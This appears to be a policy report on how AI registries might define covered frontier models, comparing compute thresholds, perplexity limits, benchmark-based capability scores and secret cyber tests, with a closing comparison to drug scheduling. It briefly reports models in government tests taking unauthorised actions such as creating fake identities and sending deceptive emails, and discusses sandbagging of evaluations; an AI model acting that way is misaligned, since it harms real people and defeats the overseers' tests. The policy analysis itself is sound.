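Training compute does not include the compute used when a model runs. A user can let a model reason at length before answering, or have it try a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that such methods can greatly change the risk from a model without any further training. Epoch AI does not infer the training compute of reasoning models such as o1 from their test scores, because their heavy use of compute at run time may change the relationship between training compute and capability.

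#### Training data

Two models with nearly the same compute can differ in the abilities that matter for safety. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because anyone would be able to download the model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent. A registry that recorded only compute would probably show the two versions as almost identical.

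The larger change came from extra training. The original K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the same tasks. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more compute spent after pre-training, so the hacking score more than doubled on the same base model, even with the cuts. The 2024 registry proposal's lower threshold for models trained mainly on high-risk data would not apply to K3.1 Pro, because it is a general model and cyberattacks were presumably a small part of its training data.

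### What OpenAI's loss figures add

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an unusually direct record of its progress in pre-training. The paper gives the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. OpenAI measured all the models on the same sample of its own code.

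Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, the loss falls by less than it did the time before.

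The flat stretch before the break weakens the case for a compute threshold at least as much as the break itself does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses though they were almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pre-training. Officials who watched only the pre-training figures would have seen little change during the years when reasoning models arrived.

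The implications of the break for compute thresholds depend on its cause. In a LessWrong comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power within a few months. A threshold would register the change to the extent that OpenAI used more compute, but to the extent that it got more from each operation, the threefold rate is out of date and fixed thresholds are losing their value faster. The loss figures alone cannot distinguish between these causes. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks that efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

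The size of the break is also in doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts this. Two broader indices of capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

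Pachocki wants AI companies to base shared safety limits partly on loss. Loss would have one clear advantage over compute as a coverage threshold, because a more efficient training method lowers loss even if compute stays the same. But Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. A limit on loss would therefore encourage developers to get more of their gains from reinforcement learning. Companies also split text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their loss figures hard to compare. And a developer cannot measure the loss of a model it has not yet trained, so loss would be a poor trigger for the early filing that New York and the EU require.

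### Ordinary models above the threshold

A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI's list of 33 models, which goes up to mid-2025, includes GPT-4 from March 2023, Inflection-2 from 2023 and a model by the Saudi oil company Aramco. None of these three was near the frontier by mid-2025. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models belonged on the list. The list counts each large training run once, so the number would be higher if a law treated fine-tuned versions as separate models.

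Two forecasts extend further into the future. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) covers only "notable" models, such as those widely used, highly cited or the best of their kind. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate the total computing power available for AI and divide it among models of different sizes according to past patterns.

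| Source | Date | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, count | Mid-2025 | 33, and possibly 22 more | 2 |
| Epoch AI, forecast | Start of 2027 | not given | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast | End of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| Epoch AI, forecast | 2030 | not given | 235 (61 to 528) |

The figures in brackets are Epoch AI's scenarios for slow and fast growth in AI investment. Its central forecast assumes that the compute of the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. At that pace, a threshold equal to the largest run's compute would be only a tenth of the new largest run's compute a year and a half later.

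The central forecast may be too high. Extending the same trend from Grok-3 would put the largest run at about 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, puts the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He was objecting to a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundred times lower, which he said could burden smaller developers and favour their richer competitors.

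Over-inclusion matters more when registration brings heavier duties. Sending the European Commission a compute estimate takes a developer very little effort, but running full safety tests on a model that nobody considers advanced would waste money and scarce experts' time. Over-inclusion also matters less if the law registers companies rather than models. The 33 models came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The revenue conditions in California and New York reduce the burden further.

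### A measure of danger or a first filter

The dispute over compute thresholds took shape in 2024. In May, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defended a limited use of them. Compute would serve as an initial filter for choosing which models officials examine more closely, and other evidence would decide what the developer must do. The paper also discussed replacements, including "effective compute", which adjusts the raw figure for better methods. If methods improved threefold a year, 10²⁵ FLOP would count for as much as 10²⁶ FLOP did about two years earlier. To apply this measure, officials would have to agree on a rate of improvement, but Davidson's point about large and small training runs means that no single rate is right for every model.

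In July the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker published a much harsher assessment, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her conclusion that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Hooker was right about the relationship. OpenAI released o1 that September, and other companies soon followed with reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability, and traced it to these models. Lawmakers still kept using compute, mostly as Heim and Koessler had proposed, with the EU's contestable presumption the clearest case.

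Treating compute as a first filter answers the complaint that a threshold captures too many models, since later review can release those that do not belong. It does much less about the models a threshold misses, because officials do not know to review them. Heim and Koessler's defence is therefore convincing only while the threshold is low enough to catch nearly all dangerous models, which becomes harder with each gain in training efficiency.

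The usefulness of training compute also depends on what the registry is meant to cover. Compute still identifies the newest and strongest models fairly well, because the leading companies continue to train on a very large scale. It works less well each year for a registry of every model above a fixed level of danger, because a developer in 2028 may be able to reach the abilities that worried legislators in 2025 with a small fraction of the computation.

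### Thresholds relative to the largest model

A law could set its compute threshold relative to the largest training run instead of fixing a number. If the largest run used 10²⁷ FLOP and the law covered every model within a factor of ten of it, the threshold would be 10²⁶ FLOP and would rise with the next record. In its own database, Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was among the top five by training compute when it came out.

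Relative thresholds keep the workload steady. Kumar and Manning forecast about 7 new models a year within a factor of three of the largest at the time of release, about 15 within a factor of ten, and 21 or 22 within a factor of about thirty. The forecasts stay roughly level from year to year, though with wide uncertainty. The registry would still grow unless entries were removed. At 15 new entries a year, it would have 60 after four years.

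A single unusually large training run can distort such a threshold. If one company trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, the threshold in the example would rise to 10²⁷, and a competitor about to release a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ would no longer have to register it, even though that model would be just as capable as before. A ranking avoids this problem but excludes the sixth-largest model, however close it is to the fifth. Both versions require officials to know the size of the largest runs, including undisclosed ones. An authority that receives confidential filings could calculate the threshold and announce it once a year so that developers could plan.

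More seriously, a relative threshold makes under-inclusion worse. Suppose a dangerous ability takes exactly the threshold amount of compute this year. If training efficiency triples over the next year, the ability will take a third as much. A fixed threshold would then be three times too high to cover it. A relative threshold that rose 4.6-fold, in line with Epoch AI's trend, would be about fourteen times too high.

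A relative threshold therefore suits a registry that watches for surprises from the newest models, which officials have the least experience with. A fixed threshold is better for tracking a known danger, such as help with building a biological weapon, but somebody has to lower it as methods improve. Neither would reliably have covered DeepSeek-R1. The EU's power to designate a model below its threshold could cover it, if officials had evidence of what the model could do.

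## Can measured capability set the threshold instead?

Training compute is a stand-in for what a model can do. A registry could instead test models and list those that score highly enough. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a capability threshold should last longer than a compute threshold, because it still works when developers learn to train more efficiently. DeepSeek-R1 fell well below the EU's compute threshold, but a good capability test would have identified it. Using a capability threshold requires someone to decide which abilities count, who tests for them and what score is high enough.

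### One score from several benchmarks

The most detailed method comes from *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The method combines a model's results on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one number. The proposal does not bind the Commission.

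The method was tried on 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects; GPQA-diamond, which has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour; the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems; and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. A full version would add two tests of models working as agents on software and machine-learning projects.

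Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and the method relies on this. It first puts the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting the average score on each and dividing by a measure of how widely the scores vary. A statistical technique called principal components analysis then finds the set of weights that spreads the models out most along a single line. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret a model's position on that line as its general capability:

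S = w₁(x₁ − m₁)/s₁ + w₂(x₂ − m₂)/s₂ + …

Here x is the model's score on a benchmark, m is the average score, s is the spread and w is the weight. Officials choose a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high has "high-impact capabilities", the AI Act's term for what makes a model a systemic risk.

The following example has three benchmarks, and all its numbers are invented.

| | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Combined score |
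|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50 | 60 | 40 | |
| Spread | 10 | 20 | 10 | |
| Weight | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 | |
| Reference model | 60 | 70 | 50 | 1.43 |
| Model X | 55 | 90 | 50 | 1.73 |
| Model Y | 70 | 60 | 40 | 1.20 |

The reference model is one spread above average in science, half a spread above in mathematics and one above in coding, so its score is 0.60 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.53 × 1 = 1.43. Model X goes on the list because its strength in mathematics makes up for its weaker science. Model Y stays off, although it is the best of the three at science. Officials would most want to find Model Y if the science benchmark tested knowledge of dangerous viruses.

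Combining scores therefore hides models that are strong in just one area. In the real data, the combined score captured only 69 per cent of the variation between models. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that the benchmarks have to match the ability of concern, and that coding tests would be no use for assessing biological abilities.

With each benchmark scored from 0 to 1, their formula was:

S = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

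The reference model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. Comparing the results with the compute figures given earlier shows that capability and compute thresholds can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Combined score | Above GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 0.52 | No |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | No | 1.11 | Yes |
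| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | 1.83 | Yes |

These scores are rough, and Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the exercise as a proof of concept with known failures. Dropping any one benchmark changed the order of the models only slightly, but small differences in scores can still decide close cases. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and two more percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have put it above GPT-4o.

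To limit the cost, the method tests models in stages. A model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing. The remaining models must score at least 40 per cent on GPQA-diamond and 45 per cent on MATH to go on to the expensive agent tests. These percentages are illustrative. Once officials have published the formula and the instructions, a developer can work out for itself whether its model belongs on the list.

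### The EU's moving standard

The formula cannot determine which model to use as the reference. The AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones but does not specify how many models belong to that group.

The choice of reference model can greatly change which models are on the list. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reference for February 2025, but thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July. Nine of their 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, scored at least as high as GPT-4o, but only two scored at least as high as o1-preview, an early version of o1. Changing the reference after five months could therefore have removed seven of the nine models from the list, though none had become less capable.

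Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months, and they expect older models to drop out as the threshold rises. That follows from the Act's wording, but it means a model can leave the EU list while it is still dangerous, which is a weakness of any relative threshold.

The European Commission can also designate a model by weighing seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act together, without a formula or a required total. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the criteria include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Because the Act refers to a model's "capabilities or an impact", the Commission might designate a model that is some way behind the leading models in capability but has a very large number of users.

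The drawback of this flexibility is that a developer cannot reliably predict the result.

### A classified test of hacking ability

The United States measures a much narrower ability. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told federal agencies to develop a classified set of tests and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, makes the final decision.

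The process is officially voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence.

Agencies finished the detailed framework by the August deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the definition covers closed-source models that are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the White House briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art"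 or "national-security risk".

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, also reported an exemption for open models. If these reports are right, the framework would not cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, whatever its score on the classified test. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the downloadable Chinese model that solved 81 per cent of its maker's hacking tasks.

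The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the framework and obtained 132 pages of records in September. Marcus (2026) says in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed it only "very partly". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it remained unclear which models it covered.

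#### Complaints about the secrecy

Critics on the left and the right have objected to the secrecy. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) accepts that officials should withhold anything that would help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine add that the government could widen or narrow the scope of its reviews without telling the public. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that the secrecy favours the large companies that have seen the rules. Some smaller developers also fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

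Other critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it "a licensing system in disguise", and the left-leaning Center for American Progress largely agrees. Cato's main example is the government's response when Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models. The government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found the rule too complex to apply and shut the models down for weeks. Fable later returned with tighter safeguards, but the government had published no standard that explained why it was too dangerous before or safe enough afterwards.

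Outsiders may also find it harder to check the government's judgement against other evidence. A June letter from Senator Budd's office cited reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its results.

#### The case for secrecy

The strongest reason for secrecy is security. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that detailed hacking benchmarks could show malicious actors how to assess or improve their own systems. Secret questions also make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass or fail the test. A Semafor column offers a milder defence, that the government has not yet worked out a method to hide. If so, officials have been deciding which models are covered without a settled test.

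These arguments justify hiding the questions and perhaps the exact threshold, since a developer that knew the threshold could aim just below it. They do not justify hiding which kinds of model are covered, who decides or how a company can challenge the decision, because that information would not help a hacker and a developer needs it to know whether the rules apply.

Unlike the Joint Research Centre's method, a cyber test would find an AI system that specialises in hacking but has an unremarkable general score. However, the government would need similar tests for biology and other dangers, because a cyber test cannot detect them.

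### Limits based on perplexity

On 23 November, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Pachocki's proposal for shared limits based on perplexity. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, called on AI companies to agree on limits on how capable their systems may become. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

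If L is a model's average loss per token, in natural logarithms, then

perplexity = e^L.

A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.41 gives a perplexity of 1.5. To use perplexity for a registry, officials would measure every model on the same hidden sample of text and list those that score below a set threshold. Further duties could begin at lower thresholds.

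Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, giving the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. His objection about reinforcement learning also applies to a registry, because a perplexity threshold would not distinguish GPT-4o from the far more capable o3.

Kaplan also argued that perplexity is easy to game. A developer trying to stay under a limit could leave out training data that resembled the test sample, which would make its model look weaker than it was. Differences in how companies split text into tokens are easier to deal with, because officials could measure loss per character instead of per token. Perplexity could still provide useful evidence about pre-training, but it should not be a registry's only test.

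### Lists of dangerous traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act identifies the systems it covers by their traits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, which are signs that a system is approaching superintelligence. A November article in the magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, argues that the bill would cover existing systems.

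An older American list shows how this can happen. President Biden's 2023 order on AI described a class of models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to produce weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards could still belong to the class.

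Some models now appear to fit the second example. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that recent models have found thousands of previously unknown flaws in software. Deception is harder to judge. Nolan reports that, in British government tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. One official might call that evading human control, while another might say the models deceived strangers, not the people overseeing them.

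A trait list written about future systems will therefore cover more existing ones each year, even if the list stays the same. That could make widely used products illegal under a ban, but it would do much less harm in a registry, because the developer would only have to file, and officials probably want to know about any model that can find thousands of software flaws. But each trait needs a test, or companies and officials will disagree about which systems have it.

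### Models that nobody understands yet

One reason to single out frontier models is that nobody can fully predict what they will do. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order partly reflected this. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the most capable models at the time had used no more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so a model above the threshold would be something new.

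The same paper discusses making unfamiliarity the legal test. The law would cover a model while its abilities and risks were poorly understood, much as American chemical law treats a substance as new if it is missing from an official inventory. Once regulators understood the model well enough, the law would stop covering it. This would keep the registry focused on new systems without regular updates to a numerical threshold.

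The difficulty is deciding when officials understand a model. The paper concludes that a law would probably need either a stand-in for unfamiliarity or a fixed procedure for the regulator. The procedure might require standard tests and a year of incident reports with no major surprises. The two models in the British tests would have stayed on the list under such a rule, because the researchers said they still did not fully understand why the models had started to attack real targets.

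Familiarity also doesn't make a model safe. Officials might fully understand that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. They could use an unfamiliarity test to decide when to end the closest scrutiny, but a model with a known danger would still need to be on the registry. New tools or further training could make a familiar model unfamiliar again.

### Problems with test scores

#### Results come too late

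A developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* concludes that capability thresholds are hard to use for regulating development, though they can still work between training and release. That leaves out much of the period when a company may be using the model internally. Nolan reports that American officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, so the American framework has the same gap.

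One remedy is to use forecasts. The EU lets developers submit forecast scores when they contest a classification, and an early version of California's SB 1047 would have covered models that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. But Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to predict specific abilities from the scale of training. It is safer to require early notice based on planned compute, then test the model once it exists and again before release.

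#### Benchmarks saturate

A benchmark stops being useful when all the best models get nearly everything right. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top three models are within one percentage point of the maximum. They thought HumanEval might have reached that point by May 2025, before they published their proposal.

Under their formula, a model with perfect results on all four benchmarks would score 4.90. OpenAI's o3-mini had already scored 3.11 in early 2025, so any later model, however capable, could score at most 1.79 more. Models of very different ability would end up with similar scores near the maximum.

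The proposed remedy is to replace saturated benchmarks at each six-month update, with advice from an expert group. But a score of 2 on the new set may not mean the same as a 2 on the old one, so officials would need to run some older models on the new set to compare the two. That is practical for open-weight models but may be impossible for a closed model that its developer has withdrawn.

#### Developers may underperform on purpose

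If a high score brings extra duties, some developers may try to get a low one, which is often called sandbagging. A company could train its model to give wrong answers on the chosen benchmarks, or test it carelessly so that it does badly.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and use statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch cheats. Officials could also keep some questions hidden. If a model did much worse on the public questions than on hidden ones of similar difficulty, that would be good evidence of cheating.

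They also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would think the model was poor. This protection is weaker, because a company could advertise good results on other benchmarks and has no customers to impress with a model it uses only internally.

The rules also need to allow for developers that remove dangerous abilities, as Moonshot tried to do with K3.1 Pro. Regulators need to know whether an ability is gone or only hidden, so a sensible check would be whether a small amount of further training brings it back.

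#### Weak testing hides ability

A model can also score badly because the test was poor. DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66, third from last among the 33 models, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, came fifth. R1 kept running out of tokens before it could submit an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues recognised the failure and said there might be others they had missed. A regulator that relied on the score would have left one of the best reasoning models of early 2025 off the registry.

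Their main remedy is to give developers exact instructions. For most question-and-answer benchmarks, the model must reason step by step without worked examples, and the developer must average the results of three runs. For agent tests, the model must have at least the tools to run commands, run Python programs and edit code. If officials get a much better result using the developer's stated method, the officials' result counts.

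Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that ordinary tools are enough for the method because it only has to rank models against one another, not find the most each can do. R1's result shows the risk in this approach, because the same token limit affected some models much more than others. A test of dangerous abilities needs a more determined effort, since an attacker will keep trying different tools and prompts.

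A high score on a sound test shows that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the test failed to bring it out. A registry can therefore add a model based on one high score. Before officials exclude or remove a model because of a low score, they should run their own tests, using better tools and questions the developer has not seen.

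## What happens when drugs and chemicals are controlled by list?

A compute threshold or a capability score describes in advance which models a law should cover. American drug law mostly relies instead on a list, to which officials add substances one at a time after examining each. Drug makers have spent more than forty years looking for substances that are not on the list, so there is a long record of how it falls behind new drugs and what happens when lawmakers add whole chemical families to it.

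### How a drug gets onto the list

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, holds drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use in the United States, such as heroin. Schedules II to V hold drugs that doctors may use, in descending order of risk. Fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, is in Schedule II, and cough medicines with a little codeine are in Schedule V.

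According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), the Act also requires almost every person or company that handles a listed drug, except patients, to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and manufacturers must register every year.

Before adding a drug, the DEA has to consider eight factors, which the United States Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024) sets out:

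- its potential for abuse;
- the scientific evidence of its effects on the body;
- the state of scientific knowledge about it;
- the history and current pattern of its abuse;
- how widespread, long-lasting and significant the abuse is;
- the risk to public health;
- how likely it is to cause dependence;
- whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already on the list.

Before listing a drug, the DEA must ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific and medical evaluation, which the FDA prepares. The DEA has to accept HHS's medical findings, and it cannot list a drug if HHS recommends against doing so. The DEA then publishes a proposal, takes comments and offers a hearing. Anyone the decision harms can challenge it in court.

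Justice O'Connor (1991), in *Daniel Touby et ux. v. United States*, cited a 1984 Senate estimate that listing a new drug typically took 6 to 12 months. Traffickers used those months to sell "designer drugs", which had much the same effect as a listed drug but a slightly different chemical make-up. More recent listings have taken years.

### The emergency route

In 1984 Congress let the government put a drug in Schedule I temporarily to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The DEA must give 30 days' notice but needs to consider only three of the eight factors (the pattern of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health). HHS can comment but has no veto. A temporary listing originally lasted one year and could be extended by six months. Since 2012 it has lasted two years and can be extended by a third year.

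Nobody can challenge a temporary order directly in court. The Supreme Court accepted this in Touby v. United States, after prosecutors charged a couple with making a drug called Euphoria while it was temporarily listed. Justice O'Connor reasoned that a defendant could still contest the listing at trial, and that anyone could challenge a permanent listing later.

Acting on less evidence leads to mistakes. In 1985 the DEA temporarily listed two chemical relatives of fentanyl, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, and later concluded that both were "essentially inactive". The listings expired automatically in 1986, which limited the damage, but the DEA did not remove the two names from the published federal regulations until 2010.

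### Fifteen years of synthetic cannabinoids

Synthetic cannabinoids are laboratory chemicals that act on the same receptors in the brain as THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis. Researchers made the early ones to study those receptors. Sellers later sprayed them on dried plants, which they sold as "herbal incense" under names such as Spice and K2. They labelled the packets "not for human consumption", partly to avoid the Federal Analogue Act, which extends drug control to some unlisted drugs that are similar to listed ones.

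American customs officers first found these products in November 2008. The DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2011) reports that poison centres had received 112 calls about them from 15 states by 24 March 2010. Nine months later the total was above 2,700, from 49 states and the District of Columbia. According to *The Spicy Story of Cannabimimetic Indoles*, the compound JWH-018 was in 76 per cent of the 2,423 herbal products that laboratories tested and reported to the DEA in 2010.

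The DEA wrote to HHS in October 2010, published its notice in November and temporarily listed JWH-018 and four other compounds on 1 March 2011. The listing came 97 days after the notice, about three times the legal minimum, and more than two years after the first seizure.

Other compounds took their place. On 16 May 2013 the agency listed three more, UR-144, XLR11 and AKB48 (DEA, 2013). In April 2019 it listed another five, including FUB-144 and FUB-AKB48, which are versions of UR-144 and AKB48 with one part of the molecule changed. It listed six more on 12 December 2023. *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (DEA, 2023), the order that listed them, describes a market in which makers change the structure slightly to avoid prosecution and keep the effect.

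By 2023 the emergency route had become slow too. The DEA notified HHS about the six compounds by letter in January 2022 and got a reply within six weeks, but did not publish its notice until April 2023. The order came nearly 23 months after the DEA's letter. One of the six, MDMB-4en-PINACA, had already appeared in 9,566 reports from American forensic laboratories when the DEA checked in March 2022.

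The permanent listing of MDMB-4en-PINACA took longer still, almost four and a half years. According to the DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), the agency asked HHS for a full evaluation in November 2021 and received it in September 2023. It proposed the listing two years later and made it final in April 2026. The temporary order would have expired before the listing was final, but the DEA extended it with one day left.

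British death records show that the replacements appeared one after another. The table gives the number of deaths involving each of five compounds, according to *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, a study of British mortality data up to 2022. A death involving several compounds can count more than once.

| Compound | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
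| 5F-ADB | 8 | 37 | 50 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4F-MDMB-BINACA | 0 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| 5F-MDMB-PICA | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| MDMB-4en-PINACA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 41 | 23 | 7 |
| ADB-BUTINACA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |

Bans explain at least part of this pattern. *“Spice”-related deaths in and around Munich, Germany* reports that 5F-ADB was still widely available in Munich almost three years after Germany banned it. Supply fell only after the compound came under international control in late 2018, and 5F-MDMB-PICA soon replaced it. 5F-MDMB-PICA and 4F-MDMB-BINACA were then also controlled internationally, and seizures of MDMB-4en-PINACA rose in 2020. *New Psychoactive Substances Intoxications and Fatalities during the COVID-19 Epidemic* describes MDMB-4en-PINACA as three times as potent as JWH-018, so banning the older compounds did not push users towards safer ones.

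### Banning cannabinoids by structure

Some countries responded by banning drugs by chemical structure instead of by name. Chemists divide most synthetic cannabinoids into four parts, called the head, linker, core and tail. A law can list the known versions of each part and ban every combination. Germany adopted such a law in 2016 and amended it in 2019. China, where much of the supply originates, banned cannabinoids built on any of seven cores in July 2021.

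China's ban seems to have had a large effect. Added together, mentions of synthetic cannabinoids in the British study fell from 112 in 2021 to 14 in 2022. Late reporting is an unlikely explanation, because mentions of ordinary cannabis barely changed, from 511 to 512. The figures cover only one full year after the ban, but no earlier ban on individual compounds produced a comparable drop across the whole group.

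After the ban, manufacturers turned to a new family of substitutes with a different core, the OXIZIDs, as *Study of the Metabolic Profiles of “Indazole-3-Carboxamide” and “Isatin Acyl Hydrazone” (OXIZID)* describes. *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material* reports that compounds with new tails similarly followed Germany's law. Two of the 14 British mentions in 2022 were of a compound outside the groups that China had controlled. Another was of a chemical with no tail, which neither the Chinese nor the British class rules covered.

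Bans on whole classes of drugs made it harder to replace each banned compound with a new one, because a chemist had to invent a new kind of structure instead of changing one known part for another. Substitution continued, though a 2017 review, *Novel Psychoactive Substances*, had predicted that class bans would "most likely put an end" to it. The European Union's drugs agency was monitoring 209 synthetic cannabinoids after 2020 and, according to *Tail-less precursors in synthetic cannabinoid production*, 254 by 2024.

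### Fentanyl and the class order

On 6 February 2018 the US DEA temporarily banned relatives of fentanyl as a class by placing all "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. The definition lists five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, at four places on it. One change replaces the propionyl group, a short carbon chain, with another group of the same chemical type. Any molecule that differs from fentanyl by one or more of these changes belongs to the class, even if nobody has ever made it.

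A definition like this grows by multiplication. If a chemist had ten options at each of the four places, including the original, there would be

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000

possible molecules, of which 9,999 would be something other than fentanyl. The real class contains thousands of chemicals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

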